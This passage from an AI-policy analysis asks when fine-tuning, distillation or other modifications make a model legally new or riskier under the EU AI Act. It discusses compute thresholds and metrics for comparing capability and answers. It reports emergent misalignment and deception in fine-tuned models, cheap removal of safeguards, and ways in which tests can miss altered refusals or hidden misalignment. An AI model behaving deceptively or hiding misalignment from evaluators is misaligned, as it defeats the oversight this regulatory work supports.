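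DeepSeek-R1 is a larger case. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 after applying reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning to its V3 model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it as on par with OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading reasoning models, with o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI also calculates the compute used to pre-train V3 from DeepSeek's figures. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 hours on H800 chips, so 14.8 trillion took 2.66 million hours. DeepSeek later disclosed the hours for R1 too.

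| Stage of R1's training | H800 hours | Share of V3's pre-training hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an intermediate version | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 itself | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives 2.788 million hours for all of V3's training, which would lower the total share to 5.3%. Either way, another company that had done the same work on V3 would have used about a sixth of the compute the one-third criterion requires. This treats an hour of reinforcement learning as equivalent to an hour of pre-training, but chips usually do fewer useful operations per hour during reinforcement learning because they spend much of the time generating text. The share in FLOP was therefore probably lower still.

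Before DeepSeek disclosed these hours, outsiders could easily have mistakenly placed R1 above the one-third threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning had 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2.1 trillion tokens in total. At eight operations per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 20% of V3's pre-training compute, which is close to the share that Erben and colleagues gave. Epoch AI suggested doubling the figure as a conservative allowance for the second round, which would bring it to about 37% and put R1 over the threshold. It had warned that the number of questions and answers per step was the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. Based on the disclosed hours, the first round appears to have used roughly a fifth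 of the compute that Epoch AI estimated.

One late stage of R1's training used far less compute than the rest. DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning from an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, which comes to 12.8 billion tokens, or 0.09% of V3's original training data. It concludes that a limited amount of such fine-tuning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggests that this is why companies such as OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

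### Large training runs that change little

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can use a great deal of compute without changing much that matters. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in a language model's general performance once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute, but the gain at that point is only about 2%. That is some 20,000 times the share of compute used for s1, for a far smaller gain, although the s1 result concerns one demanding skill rather than general performance.

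The kind of data explains much of the difference in how far modifications change a model's behaviour. A company that trains a model on another few trillion tokens of ordinary web text is mostly giving it more of what it has already learned. The company could even exceed one-third of the original compute by repeating old training data. It would then have to take on a provider's duties, even though the model might behave almost exactly as before.

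Inefficient training has a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but performs significantly worse on benchmarks. It attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better methods. If two companies aim for the same improvement in a model, the less skilled one may cross a compute threshold while the other stays below it.

Compute can't distinguish mild quantisation from severe quantisation either, because neither needs any training compute.

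### Whether a larger change in behaviour means more risk

Even a perfect measure of behavioural change would not measure risk. If a company fine-tuned a model to answer only in Finnish, nearly every output would change, but the model would be no more dangerous. If it instead removed the model's refusals on a few dangerous subjects, most users would notice no difference. Costa and Vicente note that small harmful datasets and inexpensive fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and for open-weight models no outside party can prevent this.

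Their experiments also include a large change in behaviour that didn't make a model more misaligned. They asked each version of GPT-4o to play 100 different characters and answer a questionnaire about moral views on a scale from 0 to 5. The original model answered 0 or 5 19% of the time. After training on secure code, it did so 48% of the time, even though its alignment score had gone up slightly. The version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. A regulator who looked only for a large shift in the answers would have flagged both fine-tuned models.

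Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can also misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour, most often deception. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score of 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Most models were already deceptive in about half or more of these tests before fine-tuning, so the deception score exaggerates the absolute increase. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons rose least, and no model averaged above 0.176. A regulator concerned with systemic risk would give that category much more weight than an average does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment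 as broad but uneven across questions.

Risk also depends on how people use the model. Hacker and Holweg compare a model that writes humorous birthday poems with one that gives mental health advice. The two may share an architecture and much of their training data, but errors in the second can do far more harm. They also imagine a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its training data happened to include several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. The change in the model would be tiny by any overall measure, but the harm to the professor would be severe.

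Behavioural change and risk are probably still loosely connected. A modified model that gives exactly the same answers as the original adds no risk of its own unless someone uses it differently, and a very large change in behaviour makes the original provider's tests less informative. Behavioural change is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how serious the risk is.

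### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that compute is enough to determine how dangerous a model is. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an initial filter, because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Models above the threshold would then undergo evaluations and risk assessments, whose results would determine the appropriate safety measures. Pistillo and Villalobos also treat compute as a way to select models for closer attention, and admit that it is imprecise.

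Compute thresholds make sense as a first filter for models trained from scratch. A first filter can produce some false alarms, because closer examination will clear them up, but it has to catch most of the dangerous cases. A model trained from scratch with little compute is usually weak, so a compute filter probably misses few of the most dangerous ones. A modified model, however, inherits nearly all its abilities from the original. Someone can modify one of the most capable models in the world using a millionth of its original compute, and the result can still be among the most capable. Low compute therefore doesn't indicate that a modified model is weak, and a compute filter can't be relied on to catch most of the dangerous modifications.

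A second defence is that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this view is generally accepted, citing studies of the inner workings of fine-tuned models which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer on top of existing abilities. They add that fine-tuning can considerably improve performance on narrow tasks, and show three model families that gained from fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. The s1 result also fits the generally accepted view, since 1,000 examples are surely too few to teach a model mathematics.

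If that is right, the original provider could in principle find the hidden abilities before releasing the model, and small modifications would bring no surprises. But the provider would have to test the model without its safeguards, after competent fine-tuning of every kind that somebody might try. It would also have to anticipate changes in propensity such as emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered by accident. It also makes little difference to people who might be harmed whether a modification created a dangerous ability or only made it easy to use.

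Based on their 14.4% figure, Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute once it exceeds 15% of the original, less than half the European Commission's share. That threshold would still have left out R1, at 5.5%, as well as s1 and the experiments with insecure code, which used even less.

Growth in reinforcement learning may push more modifications above the compute threshold. By DeepSeek's account, all of V3's training after pre-training took about 5,000 chip hours, while R1's took 147,000 only weeks later. Davidson's figure of less than 1% for fine-tuning no longer describes the most ambitious work on finished models. A company that applied six or seven times as much reinforcement learning as R1 received to someone else's model of V3's size would exceed the threshold of one-third of the original compute, and a model changed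 that much would probably deserve a new assessment. But if that company then published its model's reasoning, others could fine-tune their own models on it with a tiny fraction of the compute. Those models might gain much of the new ability while staying far below the threshold.

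## What makes a modification significant

If compute doesn't show which modifications matter, regulators need another way to describe the ones that do. A "significant" modification can mean one that produces a new model, changes how the model behaves, makes it riskier, or makes somebody new responsible for it. A modification can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

### Identity, behaviour, risk and responsibility

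Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every part. A developer could likewise alter every part of a model and preserve its behaviour. Regulators therefore have to choose where to draw the line, and the best place depends on what they want to achieve.

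The table shows how the answers can diverge. "New provider" refers to duties under the EU AI Act.

| Change | New model? | Different behaviour? | More risk? | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a model to other chips, with identical outputs | No | No | No | No |
| Distilling another firm's model into a close copy | Yes | Barely | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Using a general chatbot to screen job applicants | No | No | Yes | Yes, of a high-risk system |
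| Fine-tuning cheaply on insecure code | Depends on the test | Often | Often | Probably not, under the one-third criterion |
| Fine-tuning to answer only in Finnish | Depends on the test | Yes | No | Probably not, if cheap |

The entry on distillation follows Hacker and Holweg, who argue that a student model trained by a different company is generally a new model, even if it closely matches its teacher. They also hold that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system once its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand.

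CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, presents such cases as less certain. A company that licenses a chatbot to build a tool that ranks CVs clearly becomes a provider. A company's status is less clear when its HR staff use a general office assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary business users into providers.

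A significant modification is best understood as a change that materially alters a model's generality, capabilities or risk. This resembles the European Commission's overarching test but also includes non-systemic risks. The law can attach responsibility to such a change, but responsibility shouldn't be part of deciding whether the change was significant.

### The legal definition for high-risk systems

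The Act's own definition of "substantial modification" concerns AI systems, and its main use is for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under point 23 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a later change is substantial if both of these conditions hold:

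- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified high-risk system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Whether a modification is substantial therefore depends on how far the system departs from what the provider assessed, regardless of how much technical work the change took. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation define the system's intended purpose, so that purpose can change while the software stays the same.

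CERRE illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably substantial if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them. It is less clear whether smaller changes would be substantial, such as using the system for all the retailer's vacancies, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings. Each could change the risk to applicants, for instance by shifting performance across demographic groups. Whether they count as substantial depends partly on how broadly the vendor defined the scope of its initial assessment.

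The Act's definition, as CERRE notes, doesn't distinguish between changes that raise risk and changes that lower it, so a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category could also be substantial. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general guidance on EU product rules, is closer to a test of risk. A modification creates a new product if it alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way the risk assessment did not foresee, if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and if someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect.

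The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of point 23 unchanged. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation also makes another test of change important because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, high-risk systems already in service before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

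### Why the definition fits general-purpose models poorly

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered using this definition for general-purpose models but found little they could use. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so nobody can check whether the purpose has changed. The compliance condition doesn't help either, because the regulator wants to know whether a modified model is new in order to decide which duties apply to it. Only the idea of foreseen changes carries over, at least in principle.

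Another problem is that general-purpose systems have usually not gone through a conformity assessment, as CERRE points out, so there is no assessed version to compare the modified one with. Systems that act autonomously make this worse. If a provider gives its assistant the ability to plan and use other software, the assistant may start contributing to a high-risk purpose without anyone having decided to use it that way.

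### The argument from Article 25

Article 25 makes a third party the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. It contains no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg want to extend it to them by analogy, with the help of Recital 109, which limits a model provider's duties "in the case of a modification or fine-tuning" to that change. The argument has five steps:

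1. The recital can mean that only the original provider has duties after a modification, or that anyone who modifies a model can acquire them.
2. It makes little sense to place the duties on the original provider alone, because it often doesn't know about the fine-tuning.
3. The recital describes documentation of the changes as a way to comply with the Act's "value chain obligations". Hacker and Holweg take this to mean Article 25, which determines when provider status passes to another company. If only original providers had duties, there would be no chain.
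4. If modifiers had no duties, nobody would have to assess a hate-speech chatbot made from a systemic-risk model. The Act's duties for professional users of high-risk systems wouldn't apply, because such a chatbot is not a high-risk system.
5. Modifiers must therefore be able to become providers, and Article 25 supplies the condition for this, namely a substantial modification.

The second and fourth steps are persuasive reasons to want such a rule. The third is weaker, because "value chain obligations" could also mean a provider's duty to supply documentation to firms that build on its model, and the recital's example is about documentation.

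On the opposing reading, courts should respect that the legislators confined Article 25 to high-risk systems. The legislators had general-purpose models in mind when they wrote the Act, so they may have left them out of Article 25 deliberately, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles don't contain. Hacker and Holweg accept that the limit suggests the legislators intended to place the duties for general-purpose models mainly on original providers, but they reply that the legislators acknowledged in Recital 109 that Article 25 was incomplete. Endal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the article's focus on risk extends to general-purpose models.

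The European Commission already accepts that modifiers can become providers, so the dispute is now more about when they do than whether they can. The Commission can rely on Recital 97 for this without any analogy, but the analogy would add a test based on risk. Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, harmful content or help with biological weapons, even when it uses little compute. An increase in ordinary risk would trigger only the basic duties, while the heavier ones would require a change in systemic risk.

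### Product liability

Separate rules determine who must compensate victims. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024 to explicitly cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. As Hacker and Holweg explain, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer.

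The Directive adopts product safety law's threshold for a substantial modification where one exists. One possible source of that threshold is the General Product Safety Regulation, which governs consumer products. Under it, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, it alters the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk, and it was made by someone other than the end user.

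Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's definition instead. They regard the Act as the more specific product safety law for AI, so they think it should take precedence where it overlaps with the Directive. A company that became a new provider under the Act would then also become a new manufacturer under the Directive, provided it met the Directive's other conditions. Businesses would have only one concept of substantial modification to learn.

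This works well for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models the Act has no definition that could take precedence, unless a court accepts the analogy with Article 25. A court that rejected the analogy might turn to the General Product Safety Regulation. A company could then become liable as a manufacturer after a dangerous modification that used little compute, even though it wasn't a provider under the one-third criterion. It is unclear whether that regulation covers software sold on its own, because its definition of a product doesn't mention software but the Commission's guidance includes it.

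The Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumer property and the loss or corruption of consumers' data. The law professor falsely accused in a fine-tuned model's output would therefore have to rely on national tort law. The new manufacturer is also not liable for defects outside the part it modified. That limit makes sense for a car with new brakes but is difficult to apply to a neural network, where fine-tuning may alter every weight slightly.

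Hacker and Holweg suggest running the original and modified models side by side. If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, its modifier would be liable. If the original does too, its provider would be liable, and both might be if the modification made an existing fault worse. This comparison establishes who caused the harm, regardless of how much compute the modifier used.

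### Changes approved in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, it could retrain its scan-reading software on images from newer machines and release the new version if the error rate stayed within the agreed limits.

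Such a plan can still miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data under a declared plan, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the alarm system's developers validated it with the old estimates, so it may now give worse warnings although nobody has changed it. Neither system, judged on its own, has undergone a substantial modification.

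Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers of general-purpose models could plan for fine-tuning in this way, because a provider would need to calculate a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that does this and are sceptical that one will appear soon, since deep learning developers generally can't anticipate the effect of new training before they have seen the data. The same applies to unlearning and to most methods for editing a model's knowledge.

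The FDA's approach partly avoids this problem because the manufacturer must test the retrained device before release, so it doesn't have to predict the result of retraining. Testing is much easier for a device with one task than for a model with thousands of uses. A general-purpose model could pass every agreed test and still have changed in ways the tests don't cover, as the models with conditional misalignment did. The original provider also can't hold strangers who download its weights to a testing plan. Advance approval therefore seems realistic mainly for a provider's own routine updates, and only for the behaviour its tests cover.

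### Mixed, narrow and beneficial changes

Some modifications reduce one risk and increase another. For example, fine-tuning a model on chemistry textbooks might reduce its factual errors but make its answers about toxic agents more useful. Hacker and Holweg consider a substantial increase in one relevant risk enough to make a modification significant, but they would also excuse a modification that reduces several risks and increases only one, if the reduced risks are the most relevant to the model's intended purpose. These two rules can conflict, and the exception depends on an intended purpose that general-purpose models don't have. For severe harms, it seems safer not to let reductions in other risks offset an increase, because fewer factual errors don't make a chemical attack less harmful.

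A test of overall behaviour can easily miss a narrow change in one dangerous domain. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the choice between detecting broad and narrow changes normative, and they prefer to look for broad changes because the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Under that approach, a model that improved only at a few specific tasks would not count as new. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is new, but a poor way to assess risk if one of those tasks is designing a pathogen. The Commission's overarching test handles this case better because a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself to meet it.

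Safety improvements raise the opposite problem. Training a model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests might also change its answers to many ordinary questions. A test of behaviour would flag the new version, but the General Product Safety Regulation's test would not, unless the training also created a new kind of hazard. The Commission refers to a "change" in systemic risk, which could include a reduction. CERRE warns against rules so broad that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave its series support or input, and they would benefit from a lenient rule, but the concern is sound. A developer could reasonably avoid a full reassessment by showing that the risk has fallen. It should have to provide test results, because training on helpful conversations can either remove misalignment or hide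 it.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a model complies with 2% of dangerous requests in a standard test, and each of ten updates raises that rate by one percentage point. A regulator requires a new assessment after an increase of five points. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, no update triggers an assessment, even though the final model complies with 12% of the requests. Comparing each version with the original would trigger one at the fifth update, when the rate reaches 7%.

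Adding up every change, regardless of direction, can overstate how far the final model has moved from the original. If four updates raise the rate from 2% to 6% and four more bring it back to 2%, the changes total eight points, but the final model is no worse than the original on this test. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss the riskier versions that people used in between. The developer should therefore compare each version with the baseline before releasing it.

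The best baseline is probably the last properly assessed version. In the example, the developer would reassess the model at 7%, use that version as the new baseline, and reassess again at 12%. The AI Act seems to take this approach for high-risk systems, since its definition of substantial modification refers to the initial conformity assessment, and a substantially modified system counts as new and receives its own assessment. Resetting the baseline must not mean accepting the higher risk, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on risk. Without one, a model could become steadily more dangerous even if every reassessment were properly documented.

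A provider may judge each update separately and overlook the cumulative effect. CERRE therefore suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, although it notes the extra burden for companies.

A general-purpose model may have no assessed version, or a downstream modifier may not have access to it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit their original models. The files range from gigabytes to terabytes, so storage is feasible. A modifier or a court could then compare a modified model with the original, even if several companies had made changes in turn.

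### Models that become too narrow

A modification can also narrow a model so much that it no longer counts as general-purpose. The provider's duties for general-purpose models would then no longer apply. Hacker and Holweg note that developing or modifying a model to be narrow is one way to avoid those duties altogether.

While preparing its guidelines, the European Commission listed examples of narrow models, including those that can only write code, transcribe speech or enlarge images. Hacker and Holweg object to the first example because code controls things as different as medical devices, trading systems and vehicles. They would apply the exception only to models limited to specific tasks, such as correcting syntax or completing code in one programming language.

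A model sold for one purpose can still be a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, which defines the category by what a model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A language model fine-tuned on chemistry and marketed as a laboratory assistant will usually qualify, because it can still write letters and translate.

If the company really did remove those other abilities, the loss of generality would be a significant change under the Commission's test, but the company would no longer be providing a general-purpose model. The model also couldn't carry systemic risk in the legal sense, which applies only to general-purpose models. Even if it could still help someone make a chemical weapon, only other rules, such as those on high-risk systems or liability, could apply.

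## Measuring the difference between two models' behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a modification materially altered a model is to test the original and modified versions and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two methods. A tester can compare how demanding a task each model can handle in several broad domains, or compare the models' answers to the same questions.

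Comparing two models' measured abilities can give the opposite result to comparing their individual answers. If two models each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly but fail on different ones, their abilities may look identical even though many of their answers differ. If fine-tuning improves a model only on questions slightly harder than those it could already answer, its measured ability may rise substantially while most of its answers stay the same.

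### Building a capability profile

A capability profile is a set of scores for how demanding a task a model can handle in each of several domains. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scoring method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), as an alternative to average benchmark scores, which depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that scores 70% on a logic exam and 50% on a chemistry exam isn't necessarily better at logic, because the chemistry exam may be harder.

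The first step is to rate each question on ADeLe's 18 scales of demand, which run from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge of particular fields, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. For example, in one psychological test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

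Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each scale and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They had five people rate a sample of the questions and reach a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale. The researchers caution that no objectively correct rating exists, so these correlations show only that people and GPT-4o understand the scales similarly.

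In the second step, the tester runs a model on the questions and works out its success rate at each level of demand. For a given ability and level, the tester keeps only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Otherwise, a model that misread a difficult text might appear to be bad at arithmetic. The tester then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability score is the level of demand at which the curve passes 50%.

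Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. This stability helps when comparing a modified model with its original, because a company couldn't easily make the two look alike by choosing a convenient mix of easy and hard questions.

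Zhou and colleagues also used the demand ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The predictions averaged 84% for familiar kinds of questions and 75% for benchmarks left out of the predictor's training. The demand ratings therefore seem to describe something more general than performance on one set of tests, although predictions for new benchmarks are less reliable.

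Pacchiardi and colleagues don't use all 18 scales. They adopt four domains from a companion study for the Joint Research Centre on how to identify general-purpose models:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

This saves work because a developer could use the same tests to establish whether a model is general-purpose and whether a modification has changed it. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only a minor loss of sensitivity, but the loss could be serious for changes that affect risk. The four domains leave out all five knowledge scales, so fine-tuning that taught a model a lot about toxic chemicals might barely change the results. They also leave out the ability to model other people's beliefs and intentions, which is relevant to manipulation. Adding that scale would help only a little at present,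 because ADeLe has only about 300 questions that measure it.

### From two profiles to one distance

Once a tester has a profile for each model, the simplest summary of the difference is the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the domains. Another is the maximum distance, which is the size of the largest single change. If Cₒ and Cₐ are the scores of the original and altered models, and i stands for a domain, the formulas are:

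L1 distance = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Maximum distance = maxᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

The two can rank modifications differently, as this example with four domains shows.

| Changes in the four scores | L1 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.375 in every domain | 1.5 | 0.375 |

L1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it can be the same for a model that improved enormously at reasoning and one that improved slightly at everything. The maximum distance is larger for the first model, but it ignores every change except the largest.

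Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every domain into account and because the distances for successive changes can add up exactly to the overall distance. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.4, and a second company then raises reasoning by another 0.3 and comprehension by 0.2. The L1 distances are 0.4 and 0.5 for the two steps and 0.9 overall. The maximum distances are 0.4 and 0.3 for the steps and 0.7 overall, but they add up only because both companies changed reasoning most. If the second company had raised only comprehension, by 0.3, the overall maximum would have stayed at 0.4.

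The L1 distances of successive modifications add up to the total change only if no later modification reverses an earlier one in the same domain. Otherwise their sum overstates the total change, but it never understates it. A regulator that has each company's figures but no longer has the original model can therefore use the sum as a cautious substitute for a direct comparison. A regulator that has both the first and the last model can compare them directly.

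Additivity therefore seems a fairly weak reason to prefer L1. The maximum distance is better at catching the narrow improvements that may matter most for risk, and a tester can calculate both distances from the same scores. Neither distance shows whether a model got better or worse, so severe quantisation that makes a model much worse could look as significant as training that makes it much better. A regulator should therefore look at the individual gains and losses as well.

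The Joint Research Centre's companion study reports mean ability scores of 2.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. If these are averages of four domain scores, the L1 distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o is at least 4 × 1.60 = 6.4. The minimum for Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 405B, with means of 3.63 and 3.73, is only 0.4, although the latter has more than four times as many parameters. These figures compare separately released models, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report no measurements of a model before and after fine-tuning.

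### Comparing individual answers

To compare answers question by question, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA measures how much they agree beyond that:

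CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. To find the observed agreement, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds the products for each question, and averages the sums over all questions. The result is the average chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

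The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would achieve. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, the formula is:

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option.

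Suppose an original model and a modified version each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their observed agreement is 0.76. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A value of 1 means the models agree completely, 0 means they agree as much as unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less than unrelated models would. At 0.31, the modified model's answers differ greatly from the original's, even though its accuracy is the same.

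With a single definite answer to each of 1,000 questions, the result could come about like this:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models are right | 700 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 60 |
| Both are wrong but give different answers | 40 |
| Only one model is right | 200 |

An older measure called error consistency counts the 40 questions with different wrong answers as agreement because both models failed on them, so it would give a higher value, 0.375.

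An exact copy of a model can score well below 1 on CAPA, which makes the metric awkward for judging modifications. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong options 0.1 on every question. If a tester compares it with itself, the observed agreement is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3, also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. The effect is milder in real models, which are much more confident in some answers than others, but a regulator still shouldn't expect a harmless modification to score close to 1. It would be sensible to use the original model's CAPA with itself as the baseline. A simpler version of CAPA, which counts only the option each model chooses, avoids the problem but discards information about the models' confidence. It is also the only version available when a company's online service doesn't provide the probabilities.

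CAPA depends strongly on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as a drawback when deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because a tester would need either an impractically large set of benchmarks or a narrow selection that covers little of the model's overall behaviour. But the same sensitivity is useful when testing for a specific risk. A regulator worried about chemical weapons could use only chemistry questions, where a change in the answers might be obvious even if it disappeared in an average over all subjects.

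Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A fixed CAPA threshold might therefore become too low, because two unrelated models could eventually agree as much as an older model and its fine-tuned version did.

The standard version of CAPA works only for multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, testers often use another language model as a judge. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all of them gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If a company distils a model from the judge or one of its relatives, the judge may give the new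 version higher scores even if its answers are no better. Testers should therefore use several unrelated judges and have people check a sample of the grades.

### Refusals and other propensities

Capability profiles don't measure what a model is willing to do, which is the main objection to them. Suppose a model scores 4.0 in all four domains and refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons. After a little fine-tuning, it still scores 4.0 in every domain but refuses only 5% of those requests. The L1 distance and the maximum distance between the two profiles are both zero. Emergent misalignment is close to a real example of this, since the models trained on insecure code showed no detectable loss of general knowledge in Costa and Vicente's tests.

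CAPA won't reveal the change either if the questions come from ordinary exams. Even multiple-choice questions about weapons might not reveal it, because Pacchiardi and colleagues advise testers to discard any probability that a model assigns to responses other than the listed options and rescale the rest to add up to 1. For example, the original model might give a 95% probability to words that begin a refusal, 4% to option A and 1% to option B, while the modified model never refuses and gives A 80% and B 20%. After rescaling, the original also gives A 80% and B 20%, so the two models look identical. Testers should therefore record refusals separately.

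Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile but leave this for future work. Three of them have since helped to develop a way of measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first formal framework for doing so.

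The difficulty is that more of a propensity isn't always better or worse. Suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average. An overly cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of propensity levels within which a model is likely to succeed:

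P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

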